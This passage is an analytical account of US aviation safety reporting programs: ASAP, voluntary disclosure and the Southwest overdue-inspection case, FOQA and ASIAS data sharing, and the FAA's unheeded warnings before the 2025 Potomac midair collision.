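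Forester had the stronger argument about what the law said at the time, but Marcus paid more attention to the consequences of disclosure. Giving an existing report to the victims may help them a great deal and do the program little immediate harm. The harm comes later, if other pilots hear about the disclosure and report less. A judge deciding one case can easily underestimate that harm, and an airline has an obvious reason to exaggerate it.

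Comair handed over the reports in March 2008, according to AIN (2008). AeroSafety World later reported that the Flight Safety Foundation and others estimated that voluntary programs would lose about 98% of their information if participants faced prosecution and penalties. A lawsuit against an airline is a different threat, and the early evidence doesn't suggest that the programs collapsed. In January 2009, 73 airlines had 172 ASAP agreements, and the four recent breakdowns in pilots' programs had been about discipline. Those totals don't show whether pilots had become less candid.

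### The Inspector General's audit

The Transportation Department's 2009 audit began with the accidental death of a contract mechanic in El Paso, Texas, on January 16, 2006. The mechanic was looking for an oil leak on an airliner at the gate while two pilots ran the engine as a test. The pilots filed ASAP reports within a day, and the committee accepted them. Both pilots received warning letters, and FAA investigators recommended a $55,000 fine for the airline.

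An FAA inspector who was not on the committee complained to the auditors that the pilots had been reckless and that a death deserved a fuller investigation. The committee's own inspector, a former pilot for the airline, gave the confidential complaint to the committee's airline and union members. Those two members had received the pilots' reports immediately, but the inspector first saw them at the committee meeting, a week after the accident.

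The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) relies on the FAA inspector to represent the public, since the other two members of the review committee represent the airline and its employees. In El Paso, the inspector had less time to prepare and had a personal connection to the company. NASA's analysts can be biased too, but they cannot forgive a violation.

The auditors visited Delta, Comair and Continental and found that the FAA had not clearly defined the "intentional disregard for safety" that disqualified a report. They also found that some people believed ASAP was an amnesty and that even retraining was inappropriate. In the FAA's survey for fiscal year 2005, five of ten pilot committee respondents said outsiders saw the process as a "get out of jail free" card. Two of twelve said so the next year, and one of four the year after, but these samples are too small to show a trend.

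The auditors' most important criticism was that the FAA learned so little from the reports. One airline received 310 in a quarter, but the FAA's summary described only three safety improvements and left out the other reports. At another airline, problems with checklists appeared in three consecutive quarterly summaries, but the inspectors didn't look more closely. The airline's fixes may have failed, or pilots may simply have become more willing to report checklist errors, but nobody was checking. The FAA had an inspector on every committee, but its headquarters had no good way to compare what the committees heard.

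The FAA accepted seven of the audit's eight recommendations in full. It refused to exclude accidents from ASAP, arguing that employees trusted the program and might be more candid in a report written within 24 hours than in an interview with federal investigators. The auditors rejected this argument because aviation professionals had a responsibility to be candid with investigators.

The FAA was more realistic about human behavior, since people don't always tell investigators everything they should. But a candid account that stays with the committee doesn't help the NTSB. The FAA offered to find a way to give investigators the reports if the NTSB wanted them, but sharing them could make pilots less candid.

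The FAA's later changes only partly followed the audit. The 2020 circular defines reckless and intentional conduct separately and requires the program manager to distribute reports before the meeting, but it still does not exclude accidents. The auditors wanted the FAA to make clear that people who reported could face administrative action. The FAA agreed, but six years later it abolished that action for accepted reports.

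### The presumption that a report is valid

Congress gave employees who file reports some additional protection in the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018. Section 320 creates a presumption that a voluntary ASAP report about a safety problem meets the criteria for acceptance. The committee can still reject the report after a review, and if the members disagree, the FAA inspector still decides. An airline that circulates a report before the review has to attach a warning that the committee might later find it ineligible.

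The presumption helps most when the facts are unclear, because the committee now needs a reason to reject a report. If it does reject one, the employee loses the promise of no FAA enforcement, and the report loses its statutory protection from disclosure. Section 320 does not limit an airline's power to discipline its employees, and it does not create a privilege against a court order.

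## Airlines that report their own violations to the FAA, and the Southwest case of 2008

The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) protects a mechanic who reports a missed inspection, but the airline has usually broken a rule too. The Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program (VDRP) lets the airline report its own violation and avoid a fine. The report names the airline and goes to the FAA inspector who oversees it.

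The program therefore depends on an inspector who is fair enough for the airline to trust and strict enough to make it fix the problem. In 2007 an inspector accepted a disclosure from Southwest Airlines that some of its aircraft had missed safety inspections, and let those aircraft keep flying without the inspections.

### What the airline and the FAA each get

The FAA announced the policy in March 1990. The aviation lawyer Prentice (1999), in *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure*, suggests that the agency wanted companies to look for their own violations and perhaps hoped to spare its inspectors some work. The current terms are in the FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024). The FAA accepts a disclosure if:

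- the company reports the violation within 24 hours of finding it, and before the FAA learns of it some other way;
- the violation was neither reckless nor intentional;
- it does not raise a reasonable question about whether the company is qualified to operate;
- the company stopped the violation immediately; and
- it is developing a "comprehensive fix" that satisfies the FAA, including an audit of its own to check that the fix works.

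The second condition used to require that the violation be inadvertent, a requirement that has also kept some pilots from getting NASA's penalty waiver. The FAA now excludes only reckless or knowing violations, so companies can meet the condition more easily.

The FAA can still accept a disclosure if it first learned of the violation through an employee's ASAP report. Without this exception, an employee who reported a mistake could make the airline lose its own protection, and the airline would then have a reason to discourage reporting.

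The airline normally has ten business days after the FAA accepts its disclosure to send a detailed written report. The FAA's principal inspector for that part of the airline's business reviews the planned fix and monitors the work. Both the inspector and the manager of the local FAA office must agree before the agency accepts or closes a disclosure. After accepting a disclosure, the agency takes no action against the airline as long as the airline completes the fix.

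The FAA can reject a disclosure if the airline fails to carry out the fix, and it may use everything in a rejected report as evidence, which it could not do with a report to NASA. Prentice warned that the program protected companies only from fines. If a disclosure made the FAA doubt that a company was qualified, the agency could still shut it down. Prentice suggested that a company that had failed to file a mandatory report might do better to send NASA a form "and hope for the best."

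The circular does not have the force of law, but the FAA cannot always ignore it. AviationPros' *A Twist on Advisory Circular 00-58* (2009) describes a federal appeals court ruling that supported a person who had claimed immunity under the circular.

### The overdue inspections at Southwest

In 1988 a large section of an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737's fuselage tore away at 24,000 feet, killing a flight attendant. The FAA later issued an airworthiness directive, an order to deal with an unsafe condition, that required airlines to inspect older 737s for cracks. Once an aircraft had made 35,000 flights, its airline had to inspect parts of the fuselage every 4,500 flights.

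In *Actions Needed To Strengthen FAA's Safety Oversight and Use of Partnership Programs*, Scovel (2008) told a House committee how Southwest had missed these inspections. Scovel was the Transportation Department's inspector general, whose office audits the FAA. Over a period of up to nine months, Southwest had flown 46 aircraft that were overdue for inspection on 61,224 flights, carrying about six million passengers.

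Southwest said it discovered on March 14, 2007, that it had missed required inspections. The next day it told the FAA's principal maintenance inspector, Douglas Gawadzinski, that as many as 100 aircraft might be overdue. FAA rules required Southwest to ground them and the inspector to make sure it did. Instead, Gawadzinski encouraged the airline to use the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program (VDRP).

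Southwest submitted its formal disclosure on March 19, putting the number of overdue aircraft at 47, which it later corrected to 46. It stated that the violation had stopped, but the aircraft kept flying until March 23. They made 1,451 flights after Southwest first notified the FAA, carrying about 145,000 passengers. Several of the planes landed at airports where mechanics could have inspected them. When Southwest inspected the aircraft, it found cracks in five, by Scovel's count.

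Gawadzinski knew the statement was false. He later told FAA investigators that he should have grounded the aircraft, but that "politically" he had thought grounding them would hurt the FAA.

The proposed fix was also weak. Southwest said it had counseled its compliance staff about reviewing directives properly and would hire one more person. Gawadzinski accepted the fix and closed the case within weeks. Southwest's audit blamed individual error and concluded that the fix had worked. The FAA did not obtain a list of the affected aircraft until November, so for eight months it could not check whether Southwest had inspected them all.

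In March 2008 Scovel's auditors asked Southwest to verify its figures, and the airline discovered another aircraft overdue for the same inspection. By then it had disclosed eight violations of four directives since December 2006, five of them in 2008.

Southwest cited Boeing's opinion that the aircraft overdue for inspection had not posed a safety problem. Even if Boeing was right, neither Boeing nor a local inspector had the authority to waive the directive.

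### The inspectors who objected

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Critical Lapses in Federal Aviation Administration Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008) records the testimony of two FAA inspectors, Charalambe "Bobby" Boutris and Douglas Peters. Boutris had complained since 2003 about how Southwest tracked airworthiness directives. When he was assigned to inspect that system in early 2007, Southwest managers asked Gawadzinski to choose someone else.

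Boutris got the job anyway. On February 26 he told Southwest that he would also examine aircraft records, and they agreed to begin on March 15. Southwest found the missed inspections on March 14. Boutris believed the airline had searched its records because he was about to. If he was right, the prospect of an inspection prompted the disclosure as much as the promise of leniency did. Under the current circular, the FAA would ordinarily reject a disclosure made in anticipation of an inspection.

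On March 22 Boutris saw a mechanic in Chicago repairing a crack in a Southwest aircraft. He learned that the aircraft was on the overdue list and that Gawadzinski had allowed it to fly, and he reported this to the manager of the FAA office. Soon afterward, the office received an anonymous complaint against Boutris. According to the manager, Gawadzinski said it had come from a Southwest representative. The FAA removed Boutris from his oversight duties for five months while it investigated, but nobody substantiated the complaint.

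The office manager called for an investigation of the overdue aircraft in early April and lost his position on May 8. Peters testified that the manager's acting replacement picked up a photograph of Peters's family, said that this was what mattered, and warned him not to jeopardize his career and his wife's. Gawadzinski was transferred to another FAA office.

An internal FAA review had concluded in April that Southwest had knowingly operated the aircraft in violation and that Gawadzinski had condoned it. He made admissions in two further reviews. But the FAA did not begin enforcement against Southwest until November, after Boutris and Peters had gone to the House committee and to the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that handles whistleblower complaints. The committee's chairman, James Oberstar, said there had also been a death threat, which law enforcement was investigating.

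At the April 2008 hearing, the FAA's safety chief, Nicholas Sabatini, apologized to the committee and the traveling public and called one of the whistleblowers a hero, according to Defense Daily.

### The fine and the reforms

The FAA proposed fining Southwest $10.2 million in March 2008. Southwest settled a year later for $7.5 million and agreed to pay another $7.5 million if it did not complete a list of safety improvements. The $7.5 million it paid was about $1.25 for each passenger it had carried on aircraft overdue for inspection.

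The Southwest case also affected other airlines. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Oversight Hearing* (2008) notes that several of them grounded aircraft after the FAA audited their maintenance records. Neither voluntary disclosure nor routine inspection had revealed the problems behind these groundings.

The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008) made eight recommendations, and the FAA accepted six. From May 2008, a senior airline official had to sign each disclosure, and the FAA's local office manager had to approve it. Before that, Gawadzinski could accept and close a disclosure without telling his manager how serious it was. The FAA also agreed to bar former inspectors for two years from representing an airline they had inspected. A former member of Gawadzinski's staff had joined Southwest two weeks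 after leaving the FAA and was running its disclosure program when the airline reported the overdue aircraft.

The FAA refused to rotate supervising inspectors between airlines, saying that rotation would disrupt families and cost at least $12 million a year. It also resisted creating an independent office to investigate its own employees' safety concerns, and offered a new internal reporting process instead. Boutris had asked at the hearing why a new hotline would help when managers had ignored the concerns he raised openly.

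FlightGlobal reported that a House bill would require the rotation and an independent whistleblower office. Congress created the office in 2012, in a law that also required the FAA to check whether a disclosed violation had the same root cause as an earlier one.

None of these reforms abolished voluntary disclosure. The transportation secretary had appointed an outside panel to review the FAA's approach. Members of the panel wrote in AeroSafety World that they wanted to keep the disclosure programs and protect the FAA's clear right to ground aircraft.

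### When the enforcer is too lenient

Southwest told the FAA almost immediately about the aircraft that were overdue for inspection, so fear of punishment doesn't explain what went wrong. The FAA had the information it needed to protect passengers, and its inspector chose not to act on it.

The FAA is supposed to waive penalties for a disclosed violation only if the violation has ended. At Southwest, disclosure also gave the airline time to schedule inspections without canceling flights, and an airline that can gain time this way has less reason to do the work on schedule. The day after disclosing the missed fuselage inspections, Southwest disclosed that 70 aircraft were overdue for a check of their backup rudder system. It wrote that the violation had stopped, but also that finishing the checks would take about 14 days. Boutris testified that these aircraft flew for ten more days.

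Scovel called the relationship between Southwest and the FAA office "overly collaborative." Critics of such arrangements warn of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The inspector general's report found that in 2003 the FAA had defined its customers as the people and companies that used its services, without mentioning passengers. Boutris said that Southwest managers had threatened to have him removed with a phone call.

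Evidence suggests that the problem extended beyond one office. Scovel's staff found that the FAA had also reassigned an inspector who raised concerns about Northwest Airlines. A later Senate Commerce Committee investigation found that FAA managers had favored operators and undermined their own inspectors. Worthington, Gay and colleagues cite a 2020 inspector general's report that criticized the FAA's oversight of Southwest, the airline in the 2008 case. But complaints prompted several of these investigations, so the findings can't show how often FAA offices become too close to airlines.

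When a company's violation is still putting passengers at risk, someone with the power to stop it needs to know which company it is. If Southwest had reported to someone like NASA instead, Gawadzinski couldn't have granted it a favor, but NASA couldn't have grounded the aircraft. If NASA had removed the airline's name before alerting the FAA, the FAA would have known that uninspected 737s were flying but not which airline to stop. Accascina's airspace violation, by contrast, was over within minutes, so the FAA could learn from it without knowing who was involved.

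The better lesson is that one official should not decide alone whether to forgive a violation. ASAP includes a union representative as a third party alongside the airline and the FAA. Mills and colleagues argue that this helps keep an airline from deceiving the FAA on a large scale and the FAA from using reports to punish people. VDRP has no third party. The office manager's signature provides a second opinion, but from within the FAA.

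### What the FAA learned from disclosures

The FAA's case for VDRP is that airlines reveal problems its inspectors would miss. Mills and Reiss (2014), in *Secondary learning and the unintended benefits of collaborative mechanisms*, identify a less obvious benefit, which they call "secondary learning." While working out with an airline how a violation happened, an inspector also learns how the company divides up its work, which problems are common and how employees usually deal with them. Mills and Reiss argue that the airline's managers benefit from this too, since they may not know what happens on the hangar floor.

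Their evidence comes from case studies of VDRP and ASAP. For the later paper on the same two programs, Mills conducted the interviews between November 2009 and June 2010. He started with FAA headquarters staff, who helped identify airlines and local officials to approach. Most of the people he interviewed ran the programs or worked closely with them, so they were well placed to describe what they had learned, but they also had reasons to think the programs worthwhile.

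Case studies like these can show that secondary learning happens, but not how much of it there is or whether it prevents accidents. A comparison group would be hard to find because nearly every large airline takes part.

A close relationship with an airline helps an inspector learn about it, but can also be dangerous. Mills and Reiss use the Southwest case in *The role of trust in the regulation of complex and high-risk industries* to argue that trust encourages disclosure but can lead a regulator to overlook warning signs. Gawadzinski probably knew a great deal about how Southwest worked, but nothing in VDRP ensured that he would use that knowledge for the passengers' benefit.

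### The auditors return

Congress ordered another audit in 2012. The resulting report, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Further Actions Are Needed To Improve FAA's Oversight* (2014), was based on visits to ten randomly chosen airlines and the FAA offices that oversaw them, interviews with 53 inspectors, and a review of 110 disclosures.

Office managers were now approving disclosures, as the FAA had promised, but often without enough information. In 42 of the 110 cases, the file did not show that the airline had carried out its fix properly and that the fix was working. In 77, inspectors had recorded no details of any follow-up inspection. The inspectors said they kept such records in other databases, but the auditors could not match those entries to particular disclosures, partly because the FAA's confidentiality rules barred inspectors from identifying a disclosure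 in those databases.

The self-audits were unreliable too. Three of the ten airlines hadn't done them, and five had checked that they had made the promised change but not whether it worked. One airline promised to upgrade its maintenance tracking system after missing a mandatory battery inspection. The upgrade had problems, and the airline missed another inspection. Even after the second disclosure, the FAA's inspectors did not know that the upgrade was unfinished.

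Inspectors also struggled to recognize repeated violations. At eight of the ten offices, they relied mainly on experience and memory, although many offices had high staff turnover. One new inspector accepted three disclosures of flights with too few flight attendants before realizing that the FAA had already accepted nine similar ones. This complicates the earlier proposal to rotate supervisors, because although an inspector who stays for years may grow too close to an airline, a new one may not realize that the airline has already promised to fix the same problem.

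The problem was partly the FAA's form, which had no section for a violation's root cause. The form now asks for up to five root causes. The program could work well when an airline did look for the cause. One airline that disclosed installing an expired battery traced the mistake to a fault in its parts tracking system, corrected the fault, and reported no further problems with expired parts.

The FAA also did little to combine disclosures from different airlines. Three local offices had found ways to use disclosures to decide what to inspect, but the agency didn't require this and had no effective way to look for national trends. An airline could disclose a problem, receive its waiver and fix the problem without anyone checking whether other airlines had it too.

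### Correcting honest mistakes without a penalty

In 2015 the FAA extended a similar approach to people and companies that hadn't reported themselves. Under what it now calls the Compliance Program, an inspector who discovers an honest mistake or a faulty procedure can ask for retraining or a better procedure instead of seeking a penalty. The FAA still punishes anyone who violates the rules recklessly or intentionally, or who is unwilling or unable to comply. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA's John Duncan said the policy extended the protection of ASAP and VDRP to everyone in the industry and had improved communication with the companies the FAA regulates.

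If the FAA no longer penalizes honest mistakes, people have less reason to hide them from the agency, and so less need to report them through NASA. The FAA might even get more from a direct report, because an inspector could ask who was involved, examine the aircraft and insist on a repair.

But the policy also weakens the threat of a fine, which companies need as an incentive to disclose, as Mills told Federal News Network. If an airline expects the FAA to ask only for a fix when the agency finds a violation, the airline gains little by reporting it early. Some incentive remains, because VDRP offers more certainty and serious or repeated violations can still lead to fines. It is probably weakest for the minor violations that the Compliance Program was designed to handle.

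The policy doesn't give a pilot the same protection as a report to NASA. The FAA decides whether a mistake was honest after it knows who made it, and it can change the policy, as it tried to change NASA's waiver in 1979. In 2025 many people were still reporting directly to NASA, some perhaps out of habit but others probably for the extra protection.

The Compliance Program also does nothing to prevent the kind of failure that occurred at Southwest, and may make it more likely. It relies on inspectors throughout the FAA to decide when a company deserves leniency and whether its fix is good enough, the same decisions Gawadzinski got wrong. The steep fall in enforcement actions after 2015 could mean that inspectors were correcting honest mistakes without needless punishment, or that they were excusing violations they should have penalized. To find out, the FAA would have to check whether the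 companies had fixed the problems.

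## Pooled airline data and the warnings before the 2025 Washington collision

Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) pools employees' reports and flight data from across the industry. It was meant to reveal national trends that the FAA missed in individual airlines' disclosures, and by 2024 it had more than 250 members. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington, where pilots and controllers had been reporting close calls for years.

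### Data from ordinary flights

Airlines can discover some dangerous events that no one reports. In Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), an airline collects data recorded by its aircraft on ordinary flights and uses software to find events such as an approach that was too fast or too steep. The data show what the aircraft did but usually not why, so the airline may still need the pilots' account.

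If the FAA could use these recordings to punish people, airlines would have a good reason not to collect them. Section 13.401 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations therefore bars the FAA from using FOQA data in an enforcement action against the airline or its employees, if the FAA has approved the airline's program. The rule makes an exception for criminal acts, as the ban on using reports to NASA does, and also for deliberate ones. In return for this protection, the airline gives the FAA summary statistics and must have a procedure for correcting the dangers it finds.

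The regulation does not stop an airline from disciplining its own pilots. Airlines and unions usually address this in agreements that let only a "gatekeeper", often a union representative, find out who was flying.

### Who holds the pooled data

The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) program began in 2007. According to the NTSB's final report on the Washington accident, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), ASIAS can draw on hundreds of thousands of reports from pilots and controllers, radar data from more than 120 million flights, and recorded data from more than 32 million flights. Its members in 2024 included 45 airlines, 15 helicopter organizations and more than 150 general aviation organizations.

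MITRE, the contractor that removes the members' names, is a non-profit that does research for the government. Like NASA, it has no power to punish anyone. It gives members the results through online dashboards, which show other members' confidential data only in combined form. MITRE has no equivalent of NASA's public database, and outsiders usually get nothing.

Members agree to use the results for safety and not punishment. An airline can compare its own record with the combined figures for the industry, but it can't look up a named competitor's. Without that rule, an airline whose employees reported more than its rivals' employees would look more dangerous, and its managers might prefer fewer reports.

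An executive board from government and industry controls what outsiders may see in ASIAS. Under a 2012 agreement, even the NTSB can request information only about specific US airline accidents. The board must approve each request, and must approve again before the NTSB publishes any of the information. The NTSB therefore cannot use ASIAS to look for risks before they cause a crash.

### What ASIAS could predict

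Within several years of its launch, ASIAS was capturing confidential data from 95% of airline operations, but turning that data into predictions was harder. According to HSToday, the Transportation Department's inspector general audited the program in 2021 and found that the FAA did not expect to fully integrate predictive capabilities until 2025.

The auditors also found that the FAA did not let its own safety inspectors see national trends, which might have helped them decide what to check. The inspectors could see some non-confidential ASIAS data, but few used it because they had no guidance and could get similar data elsewhere. The FAA accepted all three audit recommendations and planned to carry them out by June 2022.

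Counting cockpit warnings is much easier than predicting accidents. ASIAS analysts can work out how often crews across the country get a particular warning because they know what to look for. To predict an accident, they might have to notice a combination of circumstances that nobody has thought to count, at one airport and perhaps on one rarely used runway. National comparisons can easily hide that kind of danger, as they did before the Washington collision.

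### Keeping the information from the public

Section 40123 of Title 49 of the US Code, which covers safety information given voluntarily to the FAA, shields ASAP and VDRP reports from freedom-of-information requests. The FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001) implemented the law by adding Part 193 to the agency's regulations. Information that a company must submit by law or under a contract does not count as voluntary.

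The protection covers a program only after the FAA issues an order explaining why disclosure would discourage people from providing the information and how the information helps the agency do its job. Even then, a court may order disclosure in a lawsuit, as happened to Comair.

The order the FAA finalized on October 28, 2026, covers information that people outside the agency give to the U.S. Aviation Safety Team. This group grew out of the ASIAS board and has two leaders, one from industry and one from government, according to the FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025). The group keeps a registry of possible hazards that affect more than one company and assigns those it considers genuine to specialist teams, including one for helicopters. NATA (2025), a trade association for aviation businesses, supported the proposal.

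Ryan reports that the final order protects safety reports, risk assessments and meeting records, possibly indefinitely. The protection does not cover information about possible crimes, substance abuse, intentional falsification, reckless conduct and some other misconduct. The FAA can still release information in de-identified or combined form to explain a rule change or warn the aviation industry of a danger.

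The 2025 proposal would have denied protection to information that showed a general "lack of care, judgment, or responsibility." Many honest mistakes could fit that description, so a broad reading would exclude many of the reports the FAA most wants.

The order also covers information about whether organizations have made the safety improvements the team recommended. The FAA argued that companies would share less if outsiders could see this, and that may be true. But the public has a stronger claim to know about a company that heard about a danger and decided not to act than about a pilot who misheard a controller.

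### The collision

At 8:48 p.m. on January 29, 2025, American Airlines Flight 5342, a regional jet operated by PSA Airlines, collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter about half a mile from Reagan National Airport. The jet was approaching runway 33, and the helicopter was following the Potomac on a training flight. All 64 people on the jet and the three on the helicopter died.

The helicopter was on Route 4, an FAA helicopter route along the east bank of the river with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. Jets descending to runway 33 crossed the same stretch of river. The NTSB calculated that a helicopter at 200 feet over the shoreline would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach, and that one farther out over the water would pass even closer.

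The chart had no warning about this. Several Army pilots told investigators they had assumed the altitude limit kept them clear of landing aircraft. One instructor had flown Route 4 about 200 times and met traffic for runway 33 on fewer than ten of those flights. The tower had told the instructor to wait each time, so those flights did not show how little room there was.

On the night of the accident, the controller told the helicopter's crew about the jet but did not tell them to wait. The instructor on board replied that they had the jet in sight and would stay clear of it, but the NTSB thinks the instructor was probably looking at a different aircraft. Interference had obscured the controller's words about the jet circling to runway 33, and a blocked transmission, like the one that misled Accascina, kept the crew from hearing an instruction to pass behind the jet. Their altimeter probably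 read about 100 feet too low, so they believed they were under the altitude limit when they were above it.

The jet's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, warned its pilots of nearby traffic about 20 seconds before impact. It gave no command to climb or descend because its designers had disabled those commands below 900 feet during descent, where they would cause too many false alarms.

### The close encounters on record

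After the accident, the NTSB gathered data from the reporting systems and radar records on encounters between airplanes and helicopters near the airport. ATSAP, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program, is the controllers' version of the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP).

| Source | What it contained | Period | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP reports from pilots | 85 reports of close calls | February 2020 to October 2024 | Airlines and ASIAS |
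| ATSAP reports from controllers | 26 reports of close calls | January 2011 to August 2023 | FAA air traffic branch and ASIAS |
| Reports that controllers must file | 90 reports of close calls | March 2013 to March 2024 | FAA air traffic branch and ASIAS |
| NASA's ASRS | 33 reports of close calls | 1988 to 2024 | Anyone |
| FAA's Near Midair Collision System | 30 reports, not all known to involve helicopters | January 1987 to March 2021 | Anyone, until the FAA stopped updating the public database in 2021 |
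| Army near-miss system | None near the airport | October 2019 to February 2025 | Army |
| FOQA data | 78 TCAS commands to climb or descend because of a helicopter | 2021 to 2024 | Airlines and ASIAS |
| Radar data analyzed by ASIAS | 15,214 encounters within one nautical mile and 400 feet vertically, including 85 within 1,500 feet and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | FAA air traffic branch and ASIAS |
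| Radar data from another FAA system | 348 encounters within 500 feet | January 2018 to February 2025 | FAA air traffic branch |

Some of these records describe the same events, so the rows can't be added together. The radar counts also include many flights on which the helicopter crew could see the airplane and was keeping clear of it, which was normal practice in Washington.

The written reports described several of the problems that later contributed to the accident. Pilots complained that controllers had not told them about helicopters. Controllers described the strain of handling helicopters and airplanes at the same time, as one controller was doing on the night of the collision. One pilot heading for runway 33 reported that a helicopter crew said they had the airplane in sight and then appeared to turn directly into its path.

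In April 2024 a captain wrote to NASA about a helicopter that had passed roughly 300 feet below the captain's jet on the approach to a different runway. Nobody had warned the crew about it. The captain asked for better separation between airplanes and the helicopters flying along the river.

### Reports that nobody filed

The FAA may have failed to prevent the accident because people had not reported hazards. Army personnel rarely reported them. The Army's near-miss system contained only 24 reports from more than five years, none from the Washington area, and the brigade's pilots filed no formal hazard reports in the year before the accident.

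Fear doesn't seem to have been the reason, since the NTSB found that the brigade's members generally felt comfortable raising concerns with their officers. But pilots saw safety paperwork as their safety officers' job, and those officers spent most of their time on ground safety and occupational health. Helicopter crews also often didn't know there was anything to report. If a helicopter without TCAS set off an alarm in an airliner, nobody routinely told the helicopter's crew.

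The Army could have found part of the problem from flight data, as airlines do with FOQA. Defense Department policy required the Army to have such a program, but an Army official testified that the department had declined to fund one. The FAA's radar records for the 13 months up to the accident show that 260 of the 523 helicopter flights through the northern part of Route 4 exceeded the altitude limit at least once.

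A quality control specialist who had worked in the control tower until January 2022 told the NTSB that aircraft often came closer together than the rules allowed, but that most of these events went unreported. The specialist said that managers discouraged reports because the reports made the tower "look bad," and that managers retaliated when the specialist kept raising the problem. Other controllers said they were comfortable using ATSAP, and they filed about 40 reports a year. Both accounts could be true, since an employee may describe a mistake in confidence but be reluctant to file an official report that counts against the tower.

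Comparing radar data with reports gives a rough estimate of how much went unreported. Radar showed an average of 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet, or about 67 a year. The NTSB concluded that people had reported at least 18 close calls a year. If all 67 encounters deserved a report, people reported about a quarter of them. But many of the 67 may have been routine, so the share of worrying encounters that people reported could be much higher. Either way, underreporting made the danger look smaller than it was but didn't hide it.

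### Reports that few people could see

Another explanation, which has some support, is that confidentiality kept the warnings from people who could have used them. The Army did not belong to ASIAS, so it could not see the airlines' reports or FOQA data. The FAA had a program for matching pilots' reports with controllers' reports of the same event, but neither the Army nor the civilian helicopter operators around Washington took part.

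PSA belonged to ASIAS, but the information took three to six months to reach its dashboards. The airline also had no access to the FAA's radar measurements of how close aircraft were coming to each other. Neither PSA nor the pilots' and controllers' unions identified a raised risk of collision with helicopters.

One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been setting off TCAS alarms in airliners, which is good evidence that the information would have been useful to others. The FAA could have warned operators without breaking a promise of confidentiality, because ground stations can pick up TCAS alarms without a pilot filing a report, but it had no process for doing so. The Army seldom looked at the data that the FAA did publish.

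Confidentiality also can't explain why the FAA failed to act. Its air traffic branch had some access to every civilian source in the table, and its own radar data contained the strongest evidence. The FAA had also published the route, and only the FAA could move it.

### Warnings that the FAA had

In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area as the 2025 accident. Controllers at the tower formed a working group on helicopter safety and proposed moving that part of Route 4 east, over a highway. Former members told the NTSB they raised the idea again in later years. None of them knew of a formal answer, though one recalled hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of government continuity or security. The NTSB found no documents about the proposal, so this account of it relies on the former members' memories.

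The group's next attempt is better documented. In 2022 it proposed marking three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart so that pilots and controllers would be more careful there. One was where Route 4 met the approach to runway 33. A manager in the FAA's charting office confirmed receiving a request in 2023 for changes to the chart. The office redrew some zone boundaries as the group had asked, but it rejected the hotspots because the FAA used that term only for places on the ground.

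The FAA's rules also required an annual review of the helicopter chart, but the agency could not show the NTSB that anyone had done one.

Meanwhile, the FAA's analysts monitored collision risk across the country, and Reagan National did not stand out. Aircraft near the airport received 13.9 TCAS commands per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7, which ranked it 114th of 257 airports. But this was the wrong comparison because it left out the part of the approach where jets crossed Route 4, since TCAS gives no such commands to a jet that has descended below 900 feet. The analysts also combined all the traffic at each airport, so they had no separate figure for encounters with helicopters.

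Another FAA system, which MITRE helped develop, automatically scans radar data for risky encounters. It flagged 874 near the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA staff reviewed them and classified none as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls during the same period. The reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they did not normally look for voluntary reports about the same event. A helicopter crew that had agreed to keep clear of a jet by sight might pass very close to it without breaking any rule, so a reviewer looking for violations would see nothing wrong. Tamuz had described this weakness more than twenty years earlier.

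In a presentation to the Board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Price (2026) noted that a close encounter had no standard definition. The same radar data show either 390 encounters a month or about two, depending on the distance chosen. For midair collisions, the FAA still hadn't answered Billings's question of how strong a signal must be before someone acts.

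The controllers had marked the spot where the collision later happened on a map and sent it to the FAA, so the agency didn't need hindsight or a better algorithm to find it. If the only evidence had been a pattern in the data, it would be a persuasive defense that the warnings are much easier to find now that everyone knows where the collision happened. The 85 ASAP reports of close calls were among 16,116 reports related to the airport, and a busy airport probably produces many worrying patterns that never lead to an accident.

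The evidence therefore best supports the explanation that the FAA had the warnings and failed to act on them in two separate ways. Managers turned down or did not answer the controllers' proposals, and analysts had radar data that would have supported the controllers but never used it for that purpose. More reports from pilots would not have fixed either problem.

The NTSB reached a similar conclusion. The probable cause it gave included the FAA's decision to put the route so close to a runway approach, its failure to review the routes and the available data, and its failure to act on recommendations. The NTSB also cited the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, the tower team's workload and mistakes, and the Army's failure to make sure pilots understood the errors in their altimeters.

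It also criticized the safety culture in the FAA's air traffic branch. Some employees spoke to investigators only because they had retired or were about to. At the public hearing, the NTSB separated managers from their subordinates because it was concerned that the managers' presence was influencing the answers. The FAA also repeatedly failed to give investigators information it had agreed to provide.

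### What has changed

The FAA restricted helicopter flights around the airport immediately after the accident. On March 14, 2025, about six weeks later, it removed the section of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts, despite any security reasons that had once kept the route in place. By January 2026 it had removed the whole route and begun publishing notices about areas where helicopter pilots need to take care. These notices are close to what the controllers had asked for in 2022.

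The agency also used radar data to look for similar conflicts at other airports with helicopter routes. In December 2025 it announced that a single safety management system would replace the separate ones in its branches. The Army changed its near-miss system in 2025 so that every report goes to the pilot's unit safety officer, who must respond.

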